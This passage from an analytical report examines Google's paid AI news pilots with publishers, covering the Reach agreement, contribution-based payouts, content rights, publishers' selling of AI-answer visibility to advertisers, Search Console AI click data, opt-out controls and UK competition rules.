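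Publishers may not have agreed to everything Google asked for. A company as large as CNN presumably has a better chance of getting a clause removed than a small local paper does. The contracts may well differ, so we could not infer the terms of the rest from one of them.

### The Reach agreement

The best-documented agreement in the pilot is with Reach, the British newspaper group that owns the *Daily Mirror*. The trade publication InPublishing reported it on 13 October 2026, the day Gould spoke in London. *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes both companies' statements.

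Google pays Reach for enhanced content rights to news from across Reach's portfolio in the UK and Ireland. Reach also takes part in tests of experimental AI features and new ways of delivering news. Hayley Cochrane, who runs Google's news partnerships in the UK and Northern Europe, confirmed that Google will "pay for enhanced content rights", but neither company said what those rights include.

The companies did not disclose how much Google pays, whether the fee is fixed or depends on use, how long the agreement lasts or which titles it covers. As Abu-Fadel notes, the announcement does not mention Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode, and Google did not commit to releasing the experimental features to the public.

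A remark by Reach's chief executive, Piers North, is a weak hint that Google bought rights to older articles. He said Reach's archive, live reporting and local knowledge were valuable to AI companies that want their products to stand out. An archive is of limited use for previewing today's stories, and would be more useful for answering questions about past events or training a model. But North may have been advertising to other AI companies as much as describing this deal. Reach already has an agreement with Amazon, according to Press Gazette's list of AI deals.

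Reach's accounts give some idea of how large the fee would have to be to matter. Its revenue fell 4% in 2025 to £518.4 million, a drop of a little over £20 million (Tobitt, 2026, *Reach CEO Piers North says AI approach ‘mixture of courtship and courts’*). Part of that drop came from Google Discover, where Reach's traffic fell by almost 50% in the second half of the year. Google would have to pay about £5 million a year to add 1% to Reach's revenue, and about four times that to make up for the 2025 drop.

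### Rights to display, summarise, ground and train

An AI company can use a news article in four main ways, and a publisher might agree to some and refuse others. Google has confirmed only the first two for its paid news partnerships.

| Right | What it allows | Has Google confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Showing readers more of an article than a headline and a short extract | Yes, for its news partnerships in general |
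| Summarise | Showing readers an AI-written summary of an article | Yes, because article overviews and audio briefings depend on it |
| Ground | Fetching an article when a user asks a question and basing the answer on it | Not for the News AI pilot |
| Train | Using articles to build the model itself, which keeps what it learned from them | Not for the News AI pilot |

Google has been open about grounding in some of its other deals. AAP (2025), the Australian news agency, announced that it would supply its news to make results in the Gemini app more useful and timely. CNN was less specific, saying its rights would enable "experimental features in Google products". That could include Gemini and Search as well as Google News, but CNN didn't name any of them.

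Google can already do much of this without a contract. AI Overviews and AI Mode draw on the pages Google crawls for Search unless the site uses an opt-out that Google introduced in June 2026. Sites that opt out get no traffic from those features, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Publishers can also add an older control, Google-Extended, to the file that instructs crawlers. Erickson explains that it governs whether Google may use the site's content to train future Gemini models or to ground answers in the Gemini app.

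What a publisher is selling therefore depends partly on whether it has blocked Google-Extended. If it has, a contract with broad rights would let Google use articles it has otherwise promised not to use. If it hasn't, Google already uses the articles and would mainly be buying certainty that it can keep doing so if a court or a new law later requires permission for training.

Google might also get training rights without acknowledging that it is paying for them. Digiday reported that Google told UK lawmakers it was willing to pay for access to content but not for training, and that it would not treat AI Overviews as a use of journalism that requires payment. A contract consistent with this position could tie the fee to the delivery of articles and include permission to train at no stated price. Publishers would then have granted training rights without setting a price that others could cite.

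In Europe, however, Google's Extended News Previews programme pays more than 5,500 publications for showing their content in Search, and Erickson says this includes Search's generative AI features. Google created the programme in response to a 2019 European Union law that gives press publishers rights over online use of anything longer than very short extracts of their work. The fees show that Google will pay for display in AI answers where the law gives publishers a strong enough claim, but not that it accepts a duty to pay elsewhere.

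### How the AI contribution pilot works

In the AI contribution pilot, Google pays for its existing practice of grounding AI answers on web pages. Outsiders first noticed the pilot in April 2026, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026) pointed out links to it in Google's help pages. Google confirmed the test after Davies and Guaglione asked about it in September, and called it an early-stage pilot for learning how best to reward high-quality content.

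It works as follows:

1. The owner of a site that Google has admitted to the test opts in through Search Console.
2. Google's AI answers questions in the Gemini app, AI Overviews and AI Mode, using web pages as it normally would.
3. Google judges whether any of the site's pages contributed "significantly" to each answer.
4. Search Console shows the owner how much the site has earned that month, along with some earlier months.
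5. The owner can leave at any time.

The third step determines who earns money. A page must influence the answer while the AI is generating it, according to Google's help page, quoted in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026). Pages that Google uses afterwards to confirm a fact or add links don't qualify.

Suppose somebody asks why mortgage rates have risen. Google fetches a newspaper's report on the central bank's decision, and the AI bases its explanation on it, checks one figure against a second newspaper, and links to a third for further reading. Only the first newspaper would earn anything, although the reader might see links to all three. A publisher therefore can't estimate its earnings by counting how often AI answers cite it.

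Google hasn't published a formula for calculating payments from publishers' contributions. The panel that Davies and Guaglione saw in screenshots listed the programme's name and a monthly payout. Participants told The Information that their payments rose and fell from month to month without explanation. With nothing to audit and no agreed rate to enforce, a publisher whose payment halves can't tell whether Google used fewer of its articles or paid less for each one. Schwartz reports that an executive at one participating publisher thought Google was testing a deal in which it alone sets the price of the articles it uses.

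The right to leave gives publishers some protection but little bargaining power. Leaving ends the payments, but it apparently doesn't stop Google from grounding answers on a publisher's site, which a separate opt-out in Search controls. A publisher that leaves because it is unhappy with its payout could end up supplying the same material for free.

### What the AI contribution pilot pays

Google was paying about 100 digital publishers by September 2026, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Davies and Guaglione found that the pilot had appealed more to small and midsize publishers than to large ones.

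For several small and midsize blogs and websites, the payments came to less than 0.1% of advertising revenue. At that rate, a publisher with $50 million a year in advertising revenue would receive less than $50,000 a year, possibly much less. But such a publisher may be larger than the sites behind the estimate, and nothing suggests that Google sets payments as a percentage of advertising revenue.

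The payouts quoted by Schwartz vary widely. Some smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months. Another publisher had earned $50,000 to $60,000 since joining a few months earlier, and said this was a small part of its business. One early participant was earning more than $1 million a year. That is probably more than 0.1% of its advertising revenue, since otherwise it would be selling more than $1 billion of advertising a year, and The Information's sources said the money made up a bigger share of this publisher's revenue. Google evidently values some sites' content far more than others', but nobody outside the company can say why without knowing the formula.

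For most participants, the payment probably replaces only a small part of what they lose when AI Overviews reduce clicks. Suppose the publisher with $50 million in advertising revenue gets 30% of its visits from Google search. Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies that AI Overviews cut clicks from search by roughly 15%, so the publisher would lose about 4.5% of its visits. If advertising revenue fell in proportion, it would lose $2.25 million a year, or 45 times the $50,000 payment. The 30% is an assumption, and a publisher that earns more from subscriptions or events would lose less, but the estimated loss would have to be far too high for the payment to cover the real one.

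These figures don't show what Google pays in the News AI pilot. In that pilot, Google negotiates contracts with publishers and buys additional rights, whereas in the AI contribution pilot it sets the payment itself after using the content. Forbes could be receiving far more than 0.1% of its advertising revenue, or less.

### Google's case for paying, and the critics' reply

In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, a policy paper published in June 2026, Google argues that training on publicly available web pages is fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Google compares a model in training to an art student who takes inspiration from a gallery. On this view, it owes publishers nothing for training, though it says developers should let site owners opt out through controls such as Google-Extended. Google also wants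 copyright disputes to focus on whether an AI's output copies a particular work.

Google presents payment as a voluntary addition to this. It says companies that deploy AI widely should recognise that rights holders want to benefit, and that it is "exploring new types of partnership and value-exchange models". Its two examples are the test that pays sites whose content helps ground AI answers, and deals for specialised material that is not public. Brooker (2026) reported this in *Google accepts need for ‘new value exchange’ with publishers*, a headline that goes a little further than Google's paper. In the paper, Google accepts that publishers want a new exchange and says it is trying some out, but it doesn't say that the old one has failed or commit to any level of payment.

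Google's strongest argument is that some pages are much more useful to an AI answer than others. Paying according to contribution could reward a specialist site with original reporting more fairly than lump sums that favor the companies with the best lawyers. It could also reach small sites that no AI company would bother to negotiate with. But publishers would have to trust Google's measurement, and Google has given them no way to check it.

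Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the AI contribution pilot looks less like a meaningful payout than "a legal fig leaf". They suspect Google wants to be able to tell courts and regulators that it compensates publishers, while keeping the amounts trivial. Steve Wilson-Beales, a consultant on search and content strategy, told Brooker that the policy paper would disappoint publishers because they would now have to opt out of AI uses themselves.

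The small payments and the secret formula support the critics' suspicion that Google mainly wanted something to show regulators. But Google would then have had little reason to test the programme quietly for months, and its policy paper mentions the test in a single sentence with no figures. At least one publisher also earns more than $1 million a year from the programme, a large sum if its main purpose is appearances.

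Paying publishers could create a legal risk for Google. When American judges assess fair use, they consider whether the copying harms the market for the original work. They have disagreed over whether lost licence fees for AI training count as such harm, but a publisher can point to companies that already pay as evidence that a licensing market exists. This may help explain why Google carefully describes its payments as money for "delivery", "enhanced content rights" or "contribution". The payments could be both a sincere experiment and useful in a legal defence, and the evidence doesn't show which matters more to Google.

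### What other AI companies pay

Other AI companies have agreed to pay individual publishers much larger sums. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, or nearly 1% of the publisher's revenue. The two companies also disclosed more about the rights than Google and its partners have. Amazon can train its own AI models on Times articles and show summaries and short extracts of them in products such as its Alexa voice assistant.

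If a publisher with $50 million in total revenue received the same 1%, it would get about $500,000 a year. At the AI contribution pilot's 0.1% rate, it could expect at most $50,000, even if all its revenue came from advertising. But most publishers of that size could not get a 1% deal. The New York Times has an unusually large archive and a famous name, and its case against OpenAI and Microsoft had shown that it was willing to sue.

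News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times* of London, has reportedly made deals with both OpenAI and Google. The *Journal* reported in 2024 that the OpenAI deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. National Technology News' *Google reportedly agrees AI content and tech deal with News Corp* cites a report by The Information that Google would pay the company $5 million to $6 million to develop AI-related content and products. Even if Google paid that every year, it would be about a tenth of OpenAI's annual average.

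The two News Corp deals cover different things, though. OpenAI was buying a licence to use the company's journalism, while News Corp said it "absolutely" had no AI content licensing deal with Google. We can't infer what Google would pay for articles from the low price of a development project. Its reported $60 million deal with Reddit suggests it will spend heavily on content it particularly wants. No comparable figure has emerged for any publisher in the News AI pilot.

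## What can a publisher gain when readers do not click?

A publisher can learn how AI answers use its articles, sell advertisers help with appearing in those answers, attract readers who return without searching, and perhaps influence how Google credits its work. So far, only loyal readers have clearly brought in substantial income, through subscriptions, which a publisher can sell without joining the News AI pilot. Several publishers, including Forbes, think advertisers will pay for help appearing in AI answers, but they haven't disclosed how much they earn from it.

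### Information about AI answers

A publisher has to act on information to earn anything from it. If an editor learns that AI answers often cite the site's pension guides but few readers click, they might commission fewer guides or add a calculator that a summary can't replace. An executive negotiating a licence could use the same figures to show how heavily an AI company relies on the publisher's work.

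Google already gives site owners some of this information for free. In June, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced separate reports for Search and Discover. The reports counted how often an AI feature showed a link to the site (impressions), broken down by page, country and date.

Google began adding clicks to its Search Console reports on 1 December 2026. Site owners can now see how many people reached their site from AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions). The reports still leave out the questions people asked. According to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026), Google says that many questions are unique and that publishing them would breach its privacy rules. Google will group searches into topics instead, so a newspaper might learn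 that people found it through questions about mortgages, but not which questions.

Google also said that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, found that ten sites' combined click-through rate from AI features was less than half their rate from web search.

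Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, got similar results from the sites he could check. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most. The gap was widest in Discover, where AI features made up a large part of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks. He cautions that his ten sites aren't a fair sample of the web.

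A publisher can lose visits even when its links have a good click-through rate. Suppose 1,000 people search and 100 click a newspaper's link. Google then adds an AI Overview that cites the newspaper, and now 40 people click the citation and 20 click the ordinary link. Search Console would report a click-through rate of 4% for the AI Overview, twice the ordinary link's 2%, yet the newspaper's visits would have fallen from 100 to 60. The reports can't show the 40 missing visits, or whether those readers asked a follow-up question, went to a rival or stopped reading.

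They may also combine clicks on citations with clicks on news headlines. Some AI Overviews contain a Top Stories box, the row of news headlines that Google has long shown in Search. Wilson-Beales points out that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. If they do, some publishers will overestimate how many readers click on a citation.

The most immediate financial use of the new figures is deciding whether to opt out of Google's AI features. A publisher can add up its clicks from those features to see how much traffic it would risk by opting out. Wilson-Beales notes that it wouldn't necessarily lose all of those visits, because some readers would still find it through ordinary links.

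A pilot partner might learn more than this, although no partner has confirmed what data it receives and Gould did not say what insights Forbes expects. Search Console's AI reports cover Search and Discover, while the pilot's article overviews appear in Google News. Google could plausibly report how many readers go on from a preview to the article and when listeners skip a story in an audio briefing. It could also show the preview to only some readers and let the partner see whether previews increase or reduce visits. That experiment would be very useful to a publisher, since Search Console can't measure this effect. But the findings might not apply to Search, where most readers haven't chosen a publication first.

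### Selling prominence to advertisers

Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, aims to make content more likely to appear in AI answers. It developed from search engine optimisation, which tries to move a page up the list of links. An AI search tool fetches several pages and writes an answer from parts of them, so GEO specialists try to get particular passages into the answer. They work out what customers ask, answer those questions clearly, and add structured data, which is code that labels details such as authors and prices so that software can identify them. They also try to place material on websites that AI tools often cite.

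Publishers own some of those websites. A bank can describe its savings account on its own site, but the description may be more likely to appear in an AI answer if a well-known magazine publishes it. The magazine charges the bank for branded content, meaning articles or videos that an advertiser pays for. It gets this money even if no reader visits the page.

Forbes was interested in this business months before Google named it as a pilot member. In February 2026, Gould told Digiday that clients were asking how their branded content performed when people put relevant questions to AI tools. She said Forbes's visibility had already produced "meaningful value" for longstanding branded content partners, though Forbes was not selling it as a separate product. Digiday's *Publishers explore selling AI visibility know-how to brands* also cites an analysis by Profound, an AI search optimisation company,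 that ranked Forbes as the most-cited publisher in ChatGPT. Better information about AI answers could help Forbes sell advertising as well as guide its editors.

#### Time's advertisements for AI agents

Time has gone further than most publishers. In spring 2026 it began pitching a service that compares a brand's advertising with answers about the brand from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Time puts up to 100 prompts to these tools, scores how closely the answers match the brand's message, and sells articles and videos meant to bring them closer. Digiday's *Time pitches GEO insights into a new brand offering* quotes Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, as saying that Time gets 30 million to 50 million AI citations a month. Mobian, an advertising technology company that works with Time, studied 750 brands and found that 17% of AI citations were inaccurate or didn't fit how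 the brand presents itself.

In June, Time started making copies of its pages in markdown, a plain text format that has no images or design and that software can read easily. It then began selling ads in those copies. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the first buyers included Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute. Each ad is a list of questions and answers about the brand, labelled as sponsored. Time sells one per page and charges a premium, but Howard wouldn't disclose the price.

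The advertiser is betting that an AI tool will fetch the page and repeat the brand's answers to customers. To measure success, Mobian asks AI search tools the questions from the advertisement and records whether the brand appears and how favourably and accurately the tools describe it. This test is rather generous, because an AI tool might repeat Ally's message when asked Ally's question, but a real customer may ask something different.

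Nobody yet knows whether AI tools treat advertisements like ordinary articles. Rob Derow of Boston Consulting Group told Digiday that AI companies might come to treat markdown ads as cloaking, in which a website shows search engines something different from what people see, and could then penalise the publisher. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search* noted in July that Google had already warned site owners against building separate markdown pages for AI. Some advertising buyers have doubts too. ContentGrip's *AI markdown ads draw interest, but buyers question the signal* reports that Danny Weisman of Obsessed Media thinks brands may do better to spend the money on building their reputation.

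#### Axios and Future

Axios, a pilot member, makes a similar pitch based on its article format. Its chief revenue officer, Jacquelyn Cameron, said in June that AI tools often read only the top 30% of a page. Axios puts the news and its importance first, which she thinks suits these tools. *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that Axios was using its AI prominence in talks with marketers, but gives no sales figures or client results. Howard said Time had received about half a dozen inquiries after announcing its service.

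A speaker at the same event overstated the publishers' case by saying that 84% of AI citations come from publishers. Ponsford traces the number to research by Muck Rack, which found that 84% of citations went to "earned media", a broad term for coverage that a brand doesn't pay for. Journalism made up only 27%. An advertiser can learn little from either figure about branded content, which it does pay for.

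Future, which owns Tom's Guide and Marie Claire in the US, said AI citations of its pages for a Samsung campaign grew by 28% in three months, according to Digiday. That makes the next campaign easier to sell, but it doesn't show whether Samsung sold more products.

#### The Daily Mail's tests

The Daily Mail has described its method in the most detail. It had between 12 and 15 tests with brands under way in October 2026, in the US, the UK and Australia, and planned to launch a product early in 2027. Its director of search and editorial eCommerce, Carly Steven, explained the process, which Davies (2026), in *The Daily Mail tests GEO with brands ahead of AI visibility product*, reported:

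1. The team lists prompts that people might use when researching the brand's product.
2. It runs those prompts on AI platforms over a long period, because the same prompt can produce different answers a few hours apart.
3. It checks which sources the answers cite. If government or medical sites dominate, branded content has little chance. If the answers often cite publishers but rarely mention the brand, the team sees an opening.
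4. It publishes branded content on the topic and tracks whether the brand appears more often.

In an early test for a personal finance company, the brand's visibility across the chosen prompts rose from about 50% to nearly 75%, and AI tools cited the new content for most of them. This is encouraging, and the long tracking period makes a random jump less likely. But it is one result out of a dozen or more tests, and the publisher plans to sell the service. The team would need to compare the brand with similar ones that bought nothing to rule out other causes, such as an update to the AI models.

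The advertiser has much the same problem as the publisher. Davies notes that commercial impact is hard to prove because people who see an AI recommendation don't necessarily click. The personal finance company might have gained customers who read about it in ChatGPT and visited its site a week later, or it might have gained none.

Advertising agencies tried this business too, and some struggled to make lasting revenue from AI visibility tools because clients saw limited results. Selling GEO is unlikely to make up for publishers' lost traffic, according to Digiday. In August, Digiday reported that some publishers' income from AI bots was not growing fast enough to offset the advertising revenue they were losing.

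The News AI pilot may not help much with GEO either. Ally wants to appear when somebody asks ChatGPT where to open a savings account, not when somebody browses Google News. Google reportedly offered promotion in its Gemini chatbot, which would be more relevant, particularly if Google told partners which questions led Gemini to their articles.

### Loyal readers

A reader who comes back every day can be worth far more than one who arrives from a search and leaves. If a page view earns 2 cents from advertising, a $100 annual subscription brings in the same revenue as 5,000 page views. Newsletters take longer to bring in money, but the publisher has the reader's email address and can sell sponsorship or promote subscriptions without going through Google.

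In early 2026, Digiday found that growth in subscriptions and other reader payments was speeding up at large publishers, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Guardian and the Daily Mail, even as their traffic shrank. The Daily Mail is giving games a bigger role, building sections for communities such as crime readers, and using a paywall that adapts to each reader's behaviour. Smaller publishers may find this harder to copy, since 83% of Americans don't pay for news, according to a Pew figure that Digiday cited.

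Google's main offer here is Preferred Sources, a setting that lets readers choose their favourite outlets. It became available worldwide in December 2025, and a year later Google merged it with the button for following publishers in Discover and renamed it Favorites. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover* that a reader's choices now apply in Top Stories, Discover, AI Overviews and AI Mode. A reader who chooses Forbes could therefore see it more often, even when an AI answer appears above the ordinary links.

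Use of Preferred Sources grew more than sevenfold in 2026, and people are twice as likely to click through to their preferred sites. Neither figure measures how many visits the setting adds. Sevenfold growth from a small base could leave few users. People also choose outlets they already like, so they would probably click on those more often even without the setting. An experiment that gave the setting to some readers and not others would measure the added visits, and Google is well placed to run one.

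Google presents these tools as a way for publishers to build "stronger, direct connections" with readers (Loew, 2026, *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*). The connection is less direct than a newsletter, because Google stores the reader's choice and decides what effect it has. Google was able to rename the feature and change where it applied without asking any publisher. A newspaper could keep emailing its subscribers even if Google removed Favorites.

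Many people first find a publication through search, and some of them later subscribe or sign up for a newsletter. If AI answers reduce these first visits, publishers will have fewer new readers to convert, even if their existing readers stay. Buttle, who criticised Google's earlier deals with publishers, expects Google to remain an important source of traffic for years. In *Google may buy publishers time*, Buttle (2026) argues that publishers should use those years to reduce their dependence on the company.

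None of this requires a pilot contract, though the pilot could help by paying for some of the work or by showing a publication's name to people who might later choose it.

### Influence over how Google credits sources

Publishers in the pilot might persuade Google to credit them more clearly. Small design choices can affect revenue. A link at the top of an article overview will probably get more clicks than one at the bottom, and a preview that stops before the main finding gives people more reason to open the story. For audio briefings, a publisher might ask Google to save the article to the listener's phone to read later.

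No partner has publicly identified a change that it won through the pilot. Google has improved links in other products, but this is weak evidence of partners' influence. In December 2025, it made links in AI Mode easier to click and added short introductions to them, as Briefly's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2025) noted. Google announced these changes on the same day as the pilot, so feedback from the pilot's tests can't have prompted them.

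Regulators may have had more influence over the click data. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported on 2 November that Google had nothing to announce about adding AI data to Search Console, although a UK compliance date was approaching. Four weeks later, Google released the click data to sites around the world. Google had also said in June that it might add more metrics, so the timing doesn't prove that the deadline caused the release.

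Publishers have some reason to be wary of influence that depends on Google's goodwill. Digiday's *A wish list with limits* described media executives in 2025 as cautious and resigned, because earlier partnerships with platforms had given the platforms more control. Feedback that helps Google write clearer and more accurate previews could also hurt the newspaper that provides it, because more readers may be satisfied with the preview and never open the article.

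### Does a mention earn anything by itself?

Critics argue that a publisher can't pay its reporters with citations. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said in June that people increasingly trust AI and are "not clicking on the footnotes". Axios' *As click behavior rapidly switches, open internet pays the price* (2026) reports his view that AI tools read publishers' content without paying for it. Cloudflare sells publishers tools for controlling AI bots, so Prince has a commercial interest, but click data largely support him.

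In one survey, only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The share of answers that lead to a visit may be lower still, since someone who clicks once a month could say yes.

Publishers reply that AI companies need their brands. Citing a survey, Reeves (2026) argues in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that people judge an AI answer partly by the news organisations it credits. If so, citing a respected newspaper makes Google's product more valuable, which gives the newspaper grounds to ask for a licence fee. But Reeves reported five days earlier that most users find unreliable AI answers good enough, so AI companies may not pay much for credibility.

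A mention can be valuable to a publisher without a click, but Google owns the results page and charges for advertising space on it. The publisher has to get paid another way, such as through a licence, a subscription from a reader who remembers its name, or an advertiser who wants to appear beside it. Selling to advertisers carries a risk. If AI tools cite a publisher because they rate it as reliable, filling its pages with sponsored answers could eventually make them less likely to cite it.

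All of these gains are harder to value because Google controls the measurements. A publisher's own software can usually tell that a visitor came from Google, but not whether the visitor clicked an AI Overview or an ordinary link. For that, the publisher relies on Google's Search Console, which outsiders can't audit. Publishers can check some of the data by running their own prompts, as the Daily Mail does, or by using companies such as TollBit that count visits from AI bots. But prompts show only what an AI tool answered on a particular day, and bot visits show only what it read, so neither shows how many people saw the answer. Google has that number, but its new AI figures aren't yet available through Search Console's API, so publishers have to export them by hand.

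## Why join instead of refusing, blocking or suing?

Publishers probably join because staying out would not stop Google from answering readers' questions with AI, and because the alternatives are slow, risky or expensive. Google now lets any website opt out of its AI features in Search, but a site that opts out gets no visits from those features. Britain's competition regulator forced Google to offer that choice but has not made it pay for content. In September 2026 an American judge dismissed a prominent publisher's lawsuit over AI Overviews.

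### How large a fee makes joining worthwhile?

AI Overviews and AI Mode appear in Search whether or not a particular publisher joins the News AI pilot. For joining to be worthwhile, the fee only has to exceed the extra loss that joining causes, not any loss the publisher would suffer anyway.

Suppose a publisher gets 120 million visits a year from Google and earns 2 cents from each, or $2.4 million in total. AI answers in Search then cut those visits by 30%. If the publisher joins the pilot, it loses another 2% of the original visits because some readers who would have opened the story read only the article overview.

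| Invented example | Stays out | Joins |
|---|---|---|
| Visits lost to AI answers in Search | 36 million | 36 million |
| Visits lost to article overviews | None | 2.4 million |
| Revenue lost in a year | $720,000 | $768,000 |

Joining costs this publisher $48,000, so on these numbers any larger fee leaves it better off. Its managers might feel that Google owes them $720,000, but they wouldn't recover any of that by refusing the contract. The minimum fee would still be $48,000 whether AI answers had cut visits by 10% or 50%.

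The 2% matters much more, and no publisher has disclosed an actual figure for it. It could easily be lower, because article overviews appear only on a publication's own page in Google News. The overviews might also bring in extra visits by making people curious about a story, in which case joining would be profitable even without a fee. But the pilot exists to develop new features, and a publisher agrees to its fee before it knows what they will be. If Google used the same rights for a feature in Search or the Gemini chatbot, far more people would see it and the loss could be many times larger.

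### Costs that the calculation leaves out

The $48,000 covers only lost visits. A publisher also gives Google rights to its articles, and Google has reportedly asked for broad rights. A publisher that licenses a particular use generally can't sue over it while the licence lasts.

Suppose the invented publisher sees a one-in-ten chance that a court or regulator will eventually make Google pay it $1 million, and it would give up that claim by signing the contract. The claim is worth $100,000 on average, so the minimum fee rises to $148,000. The publisher would give up much less under a one-year contract that only allowed previews in Google News.

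A low fee might also hurt the publisher later, because Google could cite it as the going rate. But any paid licence strengthens publishers' argument that a market for their content exists.

Each publisher that joins also weakens the bargaining position of those that hold out. If ten newspapers report the same interest rate decision, Google needs only one of them to explain it accurately. Now that more than 400 publications have signed, Google needs another general newspaper less than it did when it had nine named partners. An outlet with exclusive reporting is harder to replace, but rivals often repeat its main findings within hours, and Google can then use their versions.

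### Blocking Google's AI features

Until June 2026, a publisher couldn't keep its articles out of AI Overviews without hurting its position in ordinary search. Both draw on the same Google index, so blocking the search crawler would also have meant losing search traffic. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) describes roughly eighteen months in which publishers had to either lose search visibility or accept Google's terms.

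Google did offer some narrower controls, which it listed in Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. None of them removed a site from AI answers while leaving its ordinary search listing intact. Publishers now have four main options:

| Control | What it blocks | Effect on ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Block the search crawler | Google's copying of the site for Search, including its AI features | The site loses most or all of its search traffic |
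| Restrict snippets | Extracts in ordinary results and in AI Overviews | The link remains, with less text or none |
| Google-Extended | Training future Gemini models and grounding answers in the Gemini app | None |
| Search Console opt-out | AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Overviews in Discover | None on ranking, according to Google |

#### The "huge engineering project"

Google said in January 2026 that it was exploring a separate opt-out for AI features in Search. On 11 February, Google executive Sulina Connal told publishers that this was a "huge engineering project" because AI is integral to how Search works, as Tobitt reported.

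Google began testing the opt-out with some UK websites on 3 June, less than four months later. It finished rolling the opt-out out worldwide on 31 August, according to a notice quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). That speed suggests that engineering was not the main reason publishers had lacked this choice since 2024, although the work may well have been difficult and Google had probably started before February.

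#### What opting out costs

Google's AI opt-out covers several features at once, so a newspaper can't, for example, stay in AI Overviews for the links while keeping its articles out of AI Mode. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body for magazines, objects in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) that a publisher has to leave "all these different features, or none of them".

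News publishers that opt out of AI Overviews may also lose their place in some Top Stories boxes, a valuable placement. In June, Search Engine Journal reported that these boxes were appearing inside AI Overviews on American searches for trending news, citing data from NewzDash, a company that sells news-visibility tracking.

After the 30% fall, the invented publisher has 84 million visits left. Links inside AI Overviews supplied about 8% of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. At that rate, opting out would put 6.7 million visits at risk, worth about $134,000 a year. At the 21% estimated by one website that opted out, the publisher would risk about $353,000 a year.

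Some of those readers would click an ordinary link instead, and opting out might also recover visits lost to AI answers. At the 8% rate, the publisher would break even by recovering 6.7 million visits from both sources combined, nearly a fifth of the 36 million it had lost.

Opting out of Google's AI answers probably wouldn't win a publisher more clicks on routine news. If one newspaper withdraws its report on a rate decision, Google can answer from a rival's report, and the reader still has little reason to click. A publisher has a better chance with material nobody else has. At present the opt-out covers a whole site, but Google must offer UK publishers control over individual pages by 3 March 2027. They could then keep routine stories in AI answers and withhold investigations and columns.

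#### Why publishers are waiting

Few publishers seem to have tried the opt-out by November. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the product review site Trusted Reviews. He told Digiday that publishers didn't want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it produced, Abu-Fadel reported. Google had until 3 December to give UK publishers click data. Dicker expected the data shortly before Black Friday, when publishers may be reluctant to risk their sales.

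Larger publishers were cautious too. Josh Muncke, who runs generative AI at The Economist Group, said his team had not tested the controls and wanted to make "more structured, data-driven calls". Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said, "It does still matter that we're on the surfaces where users are." Her company is developing a product that helps advertisers appear in AI answers, so it would be awkward for the Daily Mail to disappear from Google's AI answers.

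Speakers at a London conference on 30 June said it would be a "travesty" if no publisher used the opt-out (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). One panellist was Eugene Huang, a co-founder of the AI company Prorata, which sponsored the discussion. Opting out would put publishers' traffic at risk, not the panellists', but publishers as a group would learn a lot if a few of them tried it.

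Google has threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opt out of AI Overviews, according to Tobitt, who cited a June *New York Post* story. If Google enforces this, a member that opts out would lose its fee as well as its AI traffic. A publisher that would gain from opting out would also need a larger fee to join, to make up for that lost gain.

Opting out also doesn't require Google to remove articles it has already used to train its models. Google may still use copies in open-source datasets, which are collections of text that anybody can download.

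### Regulation in the UK

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, has done more than any other authority to give publishers a choice. In October 2025 it designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which allows it to set rules for Google's conduct in that market. It set out the first of these in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) on 3 June, and most of the requirement took effect six months later, on 3 December. Google must:

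- let publishers withhold content collected for Search from AI training and grounding, without ranking them lower for doing so
- explain clearly how its AI uses their content
- show them how people engage with their content in Search's AI features
- take reasonable steps to credit them accurately and give readers a clear way to reach the source

The rules cover searches by people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based, so an American publisher such as Forbes gets the same protection there as *The Guardian*. For its readers in the US, Forbes depends on Google's decision to offer the opt-out worldwide. The CMA also added a provision against retaliation because publishers might fear that Google would lower their ranking in other countries if they opted out in the UK.

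#### Separate crawlers

Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for Search and AI. A publisher could then allow the search crawler, block the AI crawler and check its own server records to see which one had visited. The BBC, Guardian Media Group and several trade bodies told the regulator that new controls would be less effective than separate crawlers.

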